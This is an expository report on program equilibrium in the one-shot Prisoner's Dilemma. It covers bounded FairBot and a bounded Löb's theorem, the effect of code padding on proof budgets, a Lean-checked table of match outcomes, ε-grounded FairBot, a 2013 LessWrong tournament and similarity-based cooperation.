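When two copies of bounded FairBot meet, both play C if k is large enough. This is surprising because each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither has an instruction to go first, so it seems that both searches should run out and both bots should play D. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the bots would do. All of them, like Critch himself, either got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument for the right answer.

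Löb's theorem in its original form doesn't show this, because it guarantees that a proof exists without limiting its length. Critch proved a bounded form. Write □[n] S for "S has a proof of at most n characters". His theorem applies to any proof system that

- can represent every computable function, as Peano Arithmetic can,
- writes a number k with about lg k symbols, where lg is the logarithm to base 2 (a million takes 20 binary digits),
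- allows abbreviations, so that a long expression has to appear in full only once.

The argument also requires a limit on the length of proofs about proofs. If a statement S has a proof of at most n characters, the proof system must be able to prove that in at most E(n) characters, where E is some computable function.

Now let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows faster than E(c lg k) for every constant c. The theorem states:

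if the system proves that □[f(k)] p(k) → p(k) for every k, then there is a threshold beyond which it proves p(k) for every k.

For two copies of bounded FairBot, p(k) is "bounded FairBot with limit k plays C against its own copy", and f(k) is k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the bot finds it and plays C, which makes p(k) true, so the implication holds. By the theorem, p(k) is then true for every k above the threshold. The two copies form a program equilibrium, as two of the original FairBots do.

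The proof follows the earlier derivation of Löb's theorem, but also tracks proof lengths. It uses a function g that grows faster than lg k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) grows more slowly than f(k). A version of the diagonal lemma gives a statement X(k) that is true exactly when □[g(k)] X(k) → p(k).

1. Suppose that X(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters.
2. The system can prove that this proof exists, in at most E(g(k)) characters.
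3. From X(k) and step 2, the system can derive p(k). The combined proof takes g(k) + E(g(k)) characters plus a multiple of lg k, which is less than f(k) once k is large.
4. By assumption, a proof of p(k) within f(k) characters makes p(k) true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 prove X(k) for all large k at once. This general proof has a fixed length, and applying it to one particular k adds only a multiple of lg k. For large k the result is shorter than g(k), so the supposition in step 1 is true, and so is p(k).

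Step 5 also shows why a higher limit helps. If the general proof has N characters, a proof for one particular k needs about 2N + lg k characters plus a constant. Doubling k doubles the available space but makes the proof only one character longer, so the proof fits once k passes some threshold. The theorem doesn't give a value for this threshold.

### Critch's fairness criterion

CliqueBot can already cooperate with its own copies, so the more important result concerns programs with different texts. For these, Critch lets the budget grow with the length of the opponent's source code:

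```
def BoundedFairBot(opponent):
    budget = k + G(len(opponent))
    if proves_within(budget, "opponent plays C against me"):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

G is an increasing function that is never negative, and setting it to 0 gives the simple version. Critch calls a program A with parameter k "G-fair" if the proof system proves that

□[k + G(LengthOf(Opp))] (Opp(Aₖ) = C) → Aₖ(Opp) = C.

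In words, if there is a proof within the budget that the opponent cooperates with the program, the program cooperates with the opponent.

His theorem on different programs requires a function f that grows faster than E(c lg k) for every constant c but more slowly than k, and a G that satisfies G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ) for every length ℓ. Then any two G-fair programs A and B have a threshold r such that A with limit m and B with limit n cooperate whenever m and n both exceed r.

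The two programs may differ in programming language, in the order in which they search through proofs and in their limits on proof length. The criterion doesn't specify what a program does when it finds no proof, so even CooperateBot meets it. CliqueBot and PrudentBot don't, because they play D against CooperateBot however easy it is to prove that CooperateBot cooperates.

A bot's limit on proof length has to grow with the length of its opponent's source code, which includes the opponent's own limit. Suppose Player 2's limit is a number with 10,000 digits, written out in full. Any proof about Player 2's program has to include that number at least once, so a fixed limit of 5,000 characters would be too low for Player 1's bot.

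The growth needn't be fast. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical theorem provers. If so, f(k) = (lg k)² satisfies his conditions, and G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is large enough. An opponent of 1,000 characters would then add 7 million characters to the budget.

In this theorem, the threshold r can depend on the two programs, so no single k is guaranteed to be enough for every pair. Editing either program creates a new pair, which may have a higher threshold than the old one.

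### What padding does to the budget

An added space hardly changes the length of a proof, but a long comment may. Duclaux and colleagues use a proof system in which a proof is always at least as long as the sentence it proves. The sentence Bounded FairBot tries to prove describes how one program acts when it reads another, so it has to refer to both programs. If it quotes them in full, a long enough comment in either program pushes every proof over the limit.

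The following example is an inference from that rule, not a published result. Suppose both players submit the same 600-character bounded FairBot with k = 5,000, and this limit is enough for two plain copies to cooperate. Player 2 then adds 10,000 characters of comments. Player 1's bot now has to prove a sentence more than 10,600 characters long, which can't be done in a proof of 5,000 characters, so it plays D.

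Player 2's bot also fails, because it searches for a proof that Player 1's program cooperates with Player 2's own source code, including the comments.

| Player 2 submits | Player 1's bounded FairBot plays | Player 2's program plays | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded FairBot | C | C | 2 | 2 |
| Bounded FairBot with 10,000 characters of comments | D | D | 0 | 0 |
| CooperateBot | C | C | 2 | 2 |
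| CooperateBot with 10,000 characters of comments | D | C | 3 | −1 |

Cooperation between the two bounded FairBots is brittle by the definition used so far, but it takes a much larger edit than an extra space to end it. How large an edit it survives depends on how much of the length limit is left unused by the proof for the unedited programs.

Abbreviations don't solve the problem, since the full text still has to appear once. Critch and colleagues' code avoids quoting the opponent's source by passing it to the proof checker separately. The sentence to prove is then `opp(DUPOC_k.source) == C`, which has 24 characters however long the programs are. But a proof still has to establish what the opponent's text computes. A checker that goes through the text character by character may need steps for every character of a comment, while one that starts from a parsed program doesn't. Critch and colleagues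 don't write out the checker, so their code doesn't show which kind it would be.

If the budget grows with the length of the opponent's program, with G(ℓ) = ℓ, Player 1's budget rises to more than 15,000 characters, which is enough for the sentence, though perhaps not for the whole proof. Player 2's budget depends on the length of Player 1's program and rises only to 5,600 characters. Player 2's search still fails, so both bots still play D.

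With G(ℓ) = 7ℓ², Player 2's budget is 2,525,000 characters and the sentence fits easily, but three million characters of comments would again exceed the budget. A programmer can prevent this by making the budget also grow with the length of the bot's own text.

An encoding that drops comments makes this kind of padding harmless. In Duclaux and colleagues' system, a program is a tree of instructions with no place for comments or spacing. Player 2 could still pad the program with 10,000 characters of instructions under a condition that is never true, such as `if 1 == 2`. An encoding could drop that block, but no algorithm can find all the code that never runs, because doing so would solve the halting problem.

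### The cost of the search

Checking all strings of up to k characters would take far too long for any useful k. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are about 10²⁰ strings of up to ten characters, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years. For k = 5,000, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings. A bot that finds a proof can stop early, but against DefectBot it has to check every string before it plays D.

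Critch and colleagues chose this method for its simplicity. They point out that practical verifiers use heuristics to guide the search, and they expect their results to hold for those too. However, G-fairness requires the program to cooperate whenever a proof exists within the budget, and a heuristic that skips some strings may miss such a proof. Its programmer would have to show that it finds the proofs on which cooperation depends, and the opponent's proof system would have to be able to verify this.

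Oesterheld argues that running the opponent's code takes less computation than proving things about it. Critch and colleagues reply that proof search can take less computation if the program first tries hypotheses that could end the loop in which the programs reason about each other.

### A machine-checked table of outcomes

Researchers have to prove the outcome of each match because they can't find it by running the bots. Duclaux and colleagues do this for one proof system, Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for C and one for D, and an axiom that one of these symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

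Earlier work assumed that E(n), the length needed to prove that a proof of length n exists, is proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for their system, a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough for the bounded Löb's theorem, because the argument applies E only to proofs that are very short compared with k. With this bound, however, Critch's theorem on different programs would require a larger G(ℓ), one that grows faster than ℓ¹⁶.

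The theory is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The code has about 159,000 lines, of which 96,000 establish the bound on E. Language models wrote most of the code, but Lean rejects invalid proofs whoever writes them, so this doesn't weaken the result. Readers still have to trust ten definitions, a library of mathematical logic and Lean itself.

The table of outcomes covers twelve programs, which form 78 pairs, including each program paired with itself. Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcome for 69 of them. For each of the other nine, they list the possible outcomes and the unproved statements on which the result depends.

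The work also corrects a claim by Critch and colleagues that a bot called DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID plays D if it finds a proof of "if I play C, the opponent plays D", and C otherwise. If it finds a proof, it plays D, which makes "if I play C" false and the whole sentence true. The sentence therefore follows from its own provability, so by the bounded Löb's theorem it has a proof once k is large enough. DIMCID then defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot.

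These are some of bounded FairBot's results when both players use the same k:

| Opponent | Bounded FairBot plays | Opponent plays | Holds for |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | D | D | Every k |
| CooperateBot | C | C | Every large k |
| Bounded FairBot | C | C | Every large k |
| CupodBot | D | C | Every k |
| CupodTrollBot | Open | C | Every k |
| Bounded PrudentBot | Open | Same as bounded FairBot | Every large k |

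### CupodBot, the mirror image

CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") plays D if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent plays D against it, and C otherwise. It never exploits an opponent, because it defects only after proving that the opponent defects.

A short limit is much riskier for CupodBot than for bounded FairBot. In an example by Critch and colleagues, CupodBot with k = 10 can't prove that DefectBot defects, so it plays C and gets −1. A limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is more than enough for the proof. But if the sentence to be proved has to quote the opponent's text, a DefectBot padded with enough comments will exploit CupodBot even at this limit, whereas bounded FairBot would play D against it.

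The match between bounded FairBot and CupodBot was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their proof system. The system's axioms treat the symbols for C and D alike, so exchanging the two symbols throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

Bounded FairBot searches for a proof of "CupodBot plays C against bounded FairBot". Exchanging C and D turns each program into the other, so this sentence becomes "bounded FairBot plays D against CupodBot", which is the sentence CupodBot searches for a proof of. Therefore, either both programs find a proof or neither does.

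If both searches succeeded, bounded FairBot would play C and CupodBot would play D. But bounded FairBot would then have proved a false statement, which is impossible in a sound system. Both searches therefore fail, and each program plays its default move. Bounded FairBot plays D and gets 3, while CupodBot plays C and gets −1.

This proof requires the two programs to be exact mirror images, so it no longer applies if Player 2 adds a redundant instruction to CupodBot or changes its limit. Soundness still rules out the outcome where bounded FairBot plays C and CupodBot plays D, but the other three outcomes remain possible.

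### CupodTrollBot and the cost of proving that a search failed

CupodTrollBot defects only against CupodBot's literal text:

```
def CupodTrollBot(opponent):
    if proves_within(k, "opponent's code is CupodBot's code"):
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

Bounded FairBot's code isn't CupodBot's, so CupodTrollBot finds no proof that the two match and plays C. Cooperating in return is harder for bounded FairBot, because it has to prove, within k characters, that CupodTrollBot's search of all proofs up to k characters fails.

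A proof that a search fails may not fit within that search's own length limit. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that it plays D against itself. The program plays C if it finds one and D otherwise. If the search succeeded, the program would play C and the proof would be wrong, so the search fails and the program plays D. If every failed search had a proof of its failure within k characters, this one would too. That proof would show that the program plays D, so the search would have succeeded. Some failures must therefore take more than k characters to prove.

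In CupodTrollBot's case, the answer depends on how hard it is for the system to prove that none of its short proofs leads to a contradiction. The system can easily prove that bounded FairBot and CupodBot have different source code, so a proof that their code is the same would make it inconsistent. A proof that CupodTrollBot's search fails can therefore be extended, in a few more lines, to a proof that no contradiction can be derived in about k symbols.

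The system can prove this for any given k, since there are finitely many proofs to check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least k^ε symbols for some fixed ε above 0. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, nobody has settled whether about k symbols are enough. If bounded FairBot finds a proof within its length limit, both players get 2. Otherwise it plays D against CupodTrollBot's C, so its owner gets 3 and the other player gets −1.

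If CupodTrollBot compared the two texts directly, as CliqueBot does, bounded FairBot could follow the comparison to the first difference and conclude that CupodTrollBot plays C, provided that k is large enough. The direct-comparison version and the proof-search version would play the same action against every opponent once k is large enough for the proof search to recognise CupodBot. Replacing one algorithm with another that gives the same results is step 5 on the scale of changes, and here it may decide whether the two players cooperate. The original FairBot would cooperate with either version, since it accepts proofs of any length.

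The same open question affects bounded PrudentBot. Its check on how the opponent treats DefectBot is also limited to proofs of k characters, and bounded FairBot defects against DefectBot only because FairBot's own proof search fails. PA+1 solved this problem for the original PrudentBot, but Duclaux and colleagues point out that a stronger proof system doesn't help here and that only a higher length limit could. They prove that bounded PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot for all large k. It is not known whether it cooperates with bounded FairBot, or even with its own copies.

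### Eight programs in an evolving population

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated large populations in which programs meet at random and those that earn more than average become more common. They used the same payoffs as this report and eight programs. Four were CooperateBot, DefectBot, bounded FairBot and CupodBot. The other four run the opponent's code against simple test programs. TitForTatBot, for example, runs the opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result.

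All 1,000 simulations from random starting mixtures ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Bounded FairBot survived in every run and made up between 15% and 100% of the final population. In 955 runs, it shared the population with both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. These three programs cooperate with each other, so each earns 2 whatever the mixture.

Two of the outcomes used in these runs depend on the open question about failed searches. The simulations assumed that bounded FairBot doesn't find the proofs it needs. Under the opposite assumption, 959 of 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation stopped.

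The choice of programs also made a difference. When Duclaux and colleagues added CupodTrollBot and a similar program, DupocTrollBot, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5%. DupocTrollBot defects only against bounded FairBot's exact program and cooperates with every other program, including DefectBot.

Adding two more programs that search for proofs brought it back to 100%. One of these, CIMCIC, plays C if it proves that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. CIMCIC acts exactly as bounded FairBot does against the original eight programs, but DupocTrollBot doesn't recognise it and so plays C against it.

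These populations have no random drift and no penalty for proof search, the two mechanisms that allowed CooperateBots to spread and DefectBots to follow in the earlier arguments about FairBot. Each program also has a single fixed form, so a bounded FairBot never meets a padded copy of itself.

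## ε-grounded FairBot: running the opponent's code

Searching for proofs is an indirect way to find out what an opponent will do. The opponent's source code is a program, so a bot can also run it and see which action it returns:

```
def SimulateBot(opponent):
    return run(opponent, my_source)
```

Here `run(p, q)` runs program p with the text q as its input. SimulateBot copies the action that the opponent plays against it, so it plays C against CooperateBot and D against DefectBot. If only one player submits SimulateBot, the other does best by cooperating. But if both submit it, Player 1's program starts a copy of Player 2's, which starts a copy of Player 1's, and so on. Each copy waits for the next one to return an action, so none of them ever returns one.

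Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, ends the loop by adding a small probability ε of cooperating outright:

```
def EpsilonGroundedFairBot(opponent):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return "C"
    return run(opponent, my_source)
```

`random()` draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1, so with probability ε the bot returns C without looking at the opponent.

### One chain of simulations

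Suppose both players submit ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.01. The organiser starts Player 1's program, and the draws come out as follows:

| Program | Number drawn | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's program | 0.62 | Runs Player 2's program |
| Player 2's program, simulated | 0.35 | Runs Player 1's program |
| Player 1's program, simulated | 0.004 | Returns C |

The second program copies the C from the third, and the first copies it from the second, so Player 1's program plays C. The organiser runs Player 2's program separately, with new random numbers. That chain may differ in length, but it also ends in C, because each program either returns C or copies the other.

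Each run has a 1% chance of ending the chain, so the chain is still going after n runs with probability 0.99ⁿ. This is about 37% after 100 runs and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. It approaches 0 as n grows, so the chain halts with probability 1, although no fixed number of runs is certain to be enough.

Let R be the average number of runs in a chain. The first run always takes place, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another chain with the same average length. Therefore

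R = 1 + (1 − ε)R, which gives R = 1/ε.

For ε = 0.01, each player's program takes 100 runs on average, including the first.

### Why defection doesn't pay

Suppose Player 1 submits ε-grounded FairBot and Player 2 submits a program that plays C against it with probability q. Player 2's program receives the same input in a simulation as in the real match, so it plays C with probability q in both. Player 1's bot therefore plays C with probability ε + (1 − ε)q.

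With the payoffs used here, an opponent's cooperation is worth 3 to a player, and the player's own cooperation costs 1. Player 2's average payoff is therefore

3(ε + (1 − ε)q) − q = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

If ε is below 2/3, this payoff rises with q, so Player 2 does best by always cooperating. That gives 2, while DefectBot gives 3ε. At ε = 2/3 every q gives the same payoff, and above that DefectBot does best. Two ε-grounded FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium for any ε up to 2/3. The players can choose different values of ε, and one of them can choose 0, because the other player's ε is enough to end the chain.

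The argument works only if Player 2's program can't tell a simulation from the real match. A program that could read a clock or see which program had started it might cooperate in simulations and defect in the real match.

Unlike FairBot, ε-grounded FairBot is slightly exploitable, because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the chains longer:

| ε | Average runs against a copy | ε-grounded FairBot's owner gets against DefectBot | DefectBot's owner gets |
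|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | −0.001 | 0.003 |

Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with the outright C corresponding to the first move and the simulated action to the opponent's last move. He generalises the design to other two-player games. A programmer can turn any repeated-game strategy that responds only to the opponent's last move into a program for the one-shot game. Oesterheld explained on the podcast AXRP that the program is exactly as exploitable as the original strategy. The method doesn't cover grim trigger, a strategy that defects forever once the opponent has defected, because the program has only one earlier move to respond to.

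### Which changes to the code matter

ε-grounded FairBot uses only the action that the opponent's code returns. Extra spaces, comments, new variable names and reordered statements don't affect that action, and neither does a new algorithm with the same results. The interpreter, which is the software that runs the code, deals with all of these differences. The bot doesn't have to understand how the opponent reaches its decision, so it can also play against a large neural network about which it could prove very little.

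Padding does less harm to ε-grounded FairBot than to bounded FairBot. An interpreter skips 10,000 characters of comments almost instantly, but a proof that has to quote them may exceed its length limit.

If the opponent's program has been translated into another programming language, the bot can still run it if the bot has an interpreter for that language. If the bot can run only Python and the opponent's program is in JavaScript, `run` fails, and the bot's programmer has to decide in advance what the bot plays when that happens.

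The bot also needs enough time. With ε = 0.01, an average chain has 100 runs, about half of them of the opponent's program. If the opponent switches to an algorithm that returns the same action but takes a second instead of a millisecond, the average chain takes about 50 seconds. Under a ten-second limit, the two players will then usually fail to cooperate.

If the opponent's program never halts, ε-grounded FairBot runs forever too, unless it happens to cooperate without simulating the opponent. A bot with a timer could stop the simulation and play D.

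Filan found the long chains wasteful when he discussed them with Oesterheld on AXRP. Oesterheld suggested analysing both programs before running them. If the analysis showed that every chain between two ε-grounded FairBots ends in C, the bot could return C at once. Filan considered a simpler shortcut, where the bot first checks whether the opponent's text matches its own and cooperates if it does. He doubted that this would help much, because the other programmer may have added some spaces. But extra spaces would only delay cooperation in this design, since the bot would still simulate any opponent whose text didn't match.

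### Exploiting CooperateBot

ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could get 3 by defecting. Tit-for-tat has the same weakness, but in a repeated game a player can defect once, perhaps in round 20, and see whether the opponent reacts. A program game has only one round.

A test against DefectBot, like PrudentBot's, doesn't show whether the opponent would still cooperate if the bot itself defected. In the AXRP interview, Filan suggested running the opponent and overwriting the bot's action in the opponent's memory, but he thought this was a hack and might not be the right test. Oesterheld replied that the question would be easier to define if programs could run each other but not read each other's code, because one could then replace every call to the bot with a chosen action.

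He also described a cruder remedy, defecting against any opponent that is plainly a CooperateBot or never reads the other program's source code. He would use many such checks to win a tournament, but he finds them unsatisfying. They can also depend on superficial details. For example, if a check only tests whether a program mentions its input, a CooperateBot can pass by measuring the length of the opponent's code and ignoring the result.

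Another possibility is to tell each program who wrote its opponent. A bot could then exploit simple entries by beginners and be more careful with entries by people who have published on program equilibrium.

### A failed attempt to avoid nested simulations

A recent forum post, *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, describes an attempt to avoid the chains by testing whether the opponent is "nice", meaning that it doesn't try to exploit a player it expects to cooperate.

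The first version, the niceness tester, runs the opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the result is C. This is quick, but an opponent can detect the test. In the post's example, the opponent runs the other player's program with an empty input. CooperateBot ignores its input and returns C, so the opponent plays C against it. The niceness tester crashes when it tries to run the empty input, so the opponent plays D. The tester cooperates because its test returned C, and it gets −1 in the match.

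The second version edits the opponent's code before analysing it. Wherever the opponent would run the tester's program against the opponent's own, the tester substitutes C, then checks whether the edited code can still return D. ε-grounded FairBot passes because both branches of its edited code return C.

But the edit depends on recognising the expression `opponent(self)`. A programmer can write `dummy = opponent` and then call `dummy(self)`, which does the same thing. The post concludes that the rules would have to forbid such renaming. Otherwise, changing a name could make the tester defect against a nice program.

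Two problems would remain even with the restriction. First, two testers defect against each other, because the tester doesn't recognise its own copies, which contain no call to `opponent(self)` that it could replace. Second, the tester cooperates with BudgetBot, a program that runs its opponent for up to a second and defects if it gets no answer in time. BudgetBot is nice, but it defects if the tester's analysis takes too long. According to the post, BudgetBot can also time out against ε-grounded FairBot.

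A commenter proposed giving each program a fixed allowance of computing steps, or "gas". A program would have to give part of its allowance to any program it runs.

### Three or more players

In a three-player game, a bot may need to simulate both opponents. If each simulation starts two more with probability 1 − ε, the simulations multiply faster than they end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that, for ε below 1/2, the probability that they all halt is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is about 1% for ε = 0.01.

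The paper solves the problem by having the bots control the random numbers in their simulations. Each program receives a long list of random numbers as part of its input. If the first number is below ε, the bot acts immediately. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including its own, on the same list without the first number. If the list is 0.62, 0.35, 0.004, ... and only the third of these numbers is below ε, every branch of the simulation ends at that number, however many players there are.

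The bot can also remove more numbers from the list to see what the programs would have done at earlier stages. This makes strategies such as grim trigger possible. Many of the simulations are identical, and when ε is small, the bots have to store and reuse the results to keep the average running time finite.

The payoffs these bots can achieve depend on whether they all receive the same list. If they do, they can support any average payoffs that the players can reach together, including those that require coordinated random choices, as long as each player gets strictly more than their threat value. This result is very close to the folk theorem for programs that compare texts.

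If each program has its own private list, it has to simulate its opponents with numbers that differ from the ones their real programs use, so a simulated action may differ from the real one. The paper still proves a folk theorem for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' actions. The Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here is such a game, so the paper's bots can support any payoffs above 0 that the players can reach by randomising independently.

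### Where simulation falls short

Without shared random numbers, the result doesn't extend to every game. The paper's counterexample has three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects and the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. A pirate may instead hire a lawyer, but a single lawyer can't stop a defector. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does.

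Suppose the programs are meant to cooperate, but Pirate 1 submits one that defects with probability 3/4. This program can base its choice on a single random number, so that all the simulations in one opponent's program show the same choice. Each opponent then detects the defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other.

If both hire a lawyer whenever they detect it, they both do so with probability at most 9/16, and Pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise, Pirate 1 averages (3/4) × 14 + (1/4) × 10 = 13. The overall average is at least

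(9/16) × 9 + (7/16) × 13 = 10.75,

which is more than the 10 from cooperating. Punishing Pirate 1 by defecting doesn't help either, since Pirate 1 still gets 14 from every defection, or at least 10.5 on average. With shared random numbers, the two opponents would detect the defection together and could both hire lawyers.

The paper proves that, without shared randomness, programs that use their opponents' code only by running it cannot support a payoff of 10 gold pieces each in this game, unless they strategically fail to halt. Programs that compare source code can, because a planned 3/4 chance of defection is visible in the code even when the program happens to cooperate. Nobody has yet determined exactly which payoffs simulation can support.

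Running an opponent more than once can help. In another of the paper's examples, Player 1 can keep $3 or send it to Player 2, who then receives $6 and can keep it all or return $4. Suppose Player 1's program simulates Player 2's and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4. If Player 2's program keeps everything with probability 1/4, it receives the money 75% of the time and earns an average of $3 when it does. Its overall average is 0.75 × $3 = $2.25, compared with $2 for always returning the money. If Player 1's program requires two independent simulations to return $4, the average falls to 0.75² × $3, or about $1.69. Always returning the money is then Player 2's best choice.

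### Playing against proof-based bots

ε-grounded FairBot and the original FairBot have different source code and work in different ways, but Oesterheld proved in a 2022 note that they cooperate with each other.

Let A be "FairBot plays C" and B be "ε-grounded FairBot plays C", each against the other. PA proves every line:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □B → A | FairBot plays C if PA proves that its opponent does |
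| 2 | A → B | ε-grounded FairBot either plays C outright or copies FairBot's C |
| 3 | □B → B | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | B | Löb's theorem |

FairBot finds the proof of B and plays C, so ε-grounded FairBot also plays C. Both players get 2, and neither can gain by switching programs.

The proof requires reasoning in PA about a program that acts at random. Oesterheld handles this by treating the random choices as an additional input, an endless string of 0s and 1s. With ε = 1/128, for example, the bot cooperates outright if the first seven digits are all 0. The reasoning in PA then needs only two cases, depending on whether the string starts with seven 0s.

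The note mostly ignores limits on proof length. In practice, unless ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright, it has to run the opponent's entire proof search. Running FairBot doesn't start a long chain of simulations, because FairBot doesn't run its own opponent, but a bounded FairBot that checks every possible string would exceed any realistic time limit.

CIMCIC, which searches for a proof that its own cooperation implies the opponent's, also cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot. That implication is line 2 with CIMCIC replacing FairBot, so the proof doesn't need Löb's theorem.

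PrudentBot requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, but ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore changes PrudentBot slightly, so that it requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The modified PrudentBot cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, it cooperates when θ is 0.99 but defects when θ is 0.995.

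If 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ is suitable, any two of these four programs cooperate and form a program equilibrium. CliqueBot doesn't cooperate with any of them.

### The 2013 tournament

Participants in a 2013 tournament had already discussed ε-grounded FairBot under the name MimicBot. Alex Mennen ran the tournament on the online forum LessWrong and asked contestants to write their programs in Scheme, a version of the programming language Lisp. Each program played one round against every other entry. It received the opponent's source code as input and had ten seconds to choose an action. Contestants could not copy each other's code.

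The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a sample program that ran the opponent against a CooperateBot and cooperated if the opponent did.

Mennen's *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013) reports that the top three of 21 entries ignored the opponent's code and played at random. The winner, by Margaret Sy, scored 39 points and defected about 80% of the time. A bot that runs its opponent's code can't reliably predict a random program's move, because the program may cooperate in the simulation and defect in the match.

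Luck also affected the ranking. Three identical CooperateBots scored 24, 26 and 28. When a commenter repeated the tournament 100 times, Sy's program averaged 34.95 and fell to third place. A program by a contestant called Quinn had the best average, 37.08. It cooperated with CooperateBots but waited nine seconds before defecting against every other program, so a program that ran it twice would run out of time.

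Several programs that ran their opponents' code had technical problems. One crashed whenever the opponent used `eval`, Scheme's command for running code, because it replaced `eval` with a version that worked slightly differently.

Some entries examined the opponent's source text. One tried to recognise itself, and its author invited future contestants to put the token "LightninRoy" in their code. Another recorded the length of the opponent's program and defected if the length changed. A CliqueBot would have had no copy of itself to cooperate with under these rules, though one commenter had expected optimists to submit them.

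The last-place entry searched its opponent's code for words such as "quine". It cooperated with a program by a contestant called selbram because that program contained the word. Selbram's program, a MimicBot that also checked whether its opponent could reproduce its own code correctly, defected in every match.

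## Programs that respond to degrees of similarity

A bot that searches for proofs or runs its opponent needs the opponent's entire code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study programs that receive only a single number measuring how different the two programs are. CliqueBot in effect uses such a number with just two values, "same" and "different". With a finer scale, a small edit might change the number only slightly and preserve most of the cooperation.

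### A threshold for cooperation

The simplest program of this kind plays C if the difference is at most some threshold θ:

```
def ThresholdBot(difference):
    if difference <= theta:
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

The bot never sees the opponent's text, so someone else has to supply the number, such as a mediator whom both players trust. In the paper's main example, both players submit ThresholdBots and choose only θ. Each bot receives

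|θ₁ − θ₂| + Z,

where Z is random noise. Suppose that Z is uniform between 0 and 1, with a separate draw for each bot.

If both players choose θ = 1, the difference before noise is 0, so neither reading exceeds 1 and both bots play C. If Player 1 lowers the threshold to 0.9, the difference becomes 0.1. Player 2's bot plays C if 0.1 + Z ≤ 1, which has probability 90%. Player 1's bot plays C if 0.1 + Z ≤ 0.9, which has probability 80%. A player's payoff rises by 3 when the opponent cooperates and falls by 1 when the player cooperates, so on average Player 1 gains 0.2 by cooperating less often but loses 0.3 because Player 2 also cooperates less often.

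| Player 1's θ | Player 1's bot plays C | Player 2's bot plays C | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 100% | 90% | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 99% | 1.99 | 1.95 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 does best by matching Player 2's threshold, but loses little by missing it slightly. With CliqueBots, any mismatch makes each player lose the full 2. ThresholdBot's tolerance also makes it exploitable. Player 2 gets −0.5 if Player 1 chooses 0.5, although Player 1 also loses by that choice.

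### When the equilibrium holds

Lowering a threshold by a small amount x reduces the player's own probability of cooperating by 2x and the opponent's by x. A player therefore gains nothing by doing this if the opponent's cooperation is worth at least twice what the player loses by cooperating. In that case, two ThresholdBots are in equilibrium at any shared threshold above 0 and at most 1, so the players still have to settle on one. For example, two bots with θ = 0.6 each cooperate 60% of the time and earn 1.2, and neither player can earn more by changing only their own bot. Two bots with thresholds of 0 or less are also in equilibrium, but they always defect.

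Without noise, if both players had θ = 1, Player 1 could switch to 0.4. The difference of 0.6 would be above Player 1's threshold but below Player 2's, so Player 1 would defect while Player 2 cooperated, and Player 1 would get 3. Noise prevents this switch from paying off because every small step away from the opponent's threshold makes the opponent a little less likely to cooperate. Without noise, the only cooperative equilibrium has both thresholds at exactly 0, where each bot cooperates only with an exact copy.

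More noise of the same kind does not reduce cooperation, since players can raise their thresholds in proportion. Noise without an upper limit rules out full cooperation, because some readings will exceed any threshold. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve and each player gains exactly twice as much from the opponent's cooperation as it loses by cooperating. The players' common threshold can then be no higher than the value at which the curve peaks, so they cooperate at most half the time.

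Forged readings are more dangerous. Oesterheld and colleagues consider players who can sometimes force the other bot's reading to 0. If a forgery succeeds with probability f, then with the payoffs used here, a player who always defects gets 3f on average against an opponent who cooperates at a reading of 0. This is more than the 2 from full cooperation when f is above 2/3.

### Which outcomes a difference measure can support

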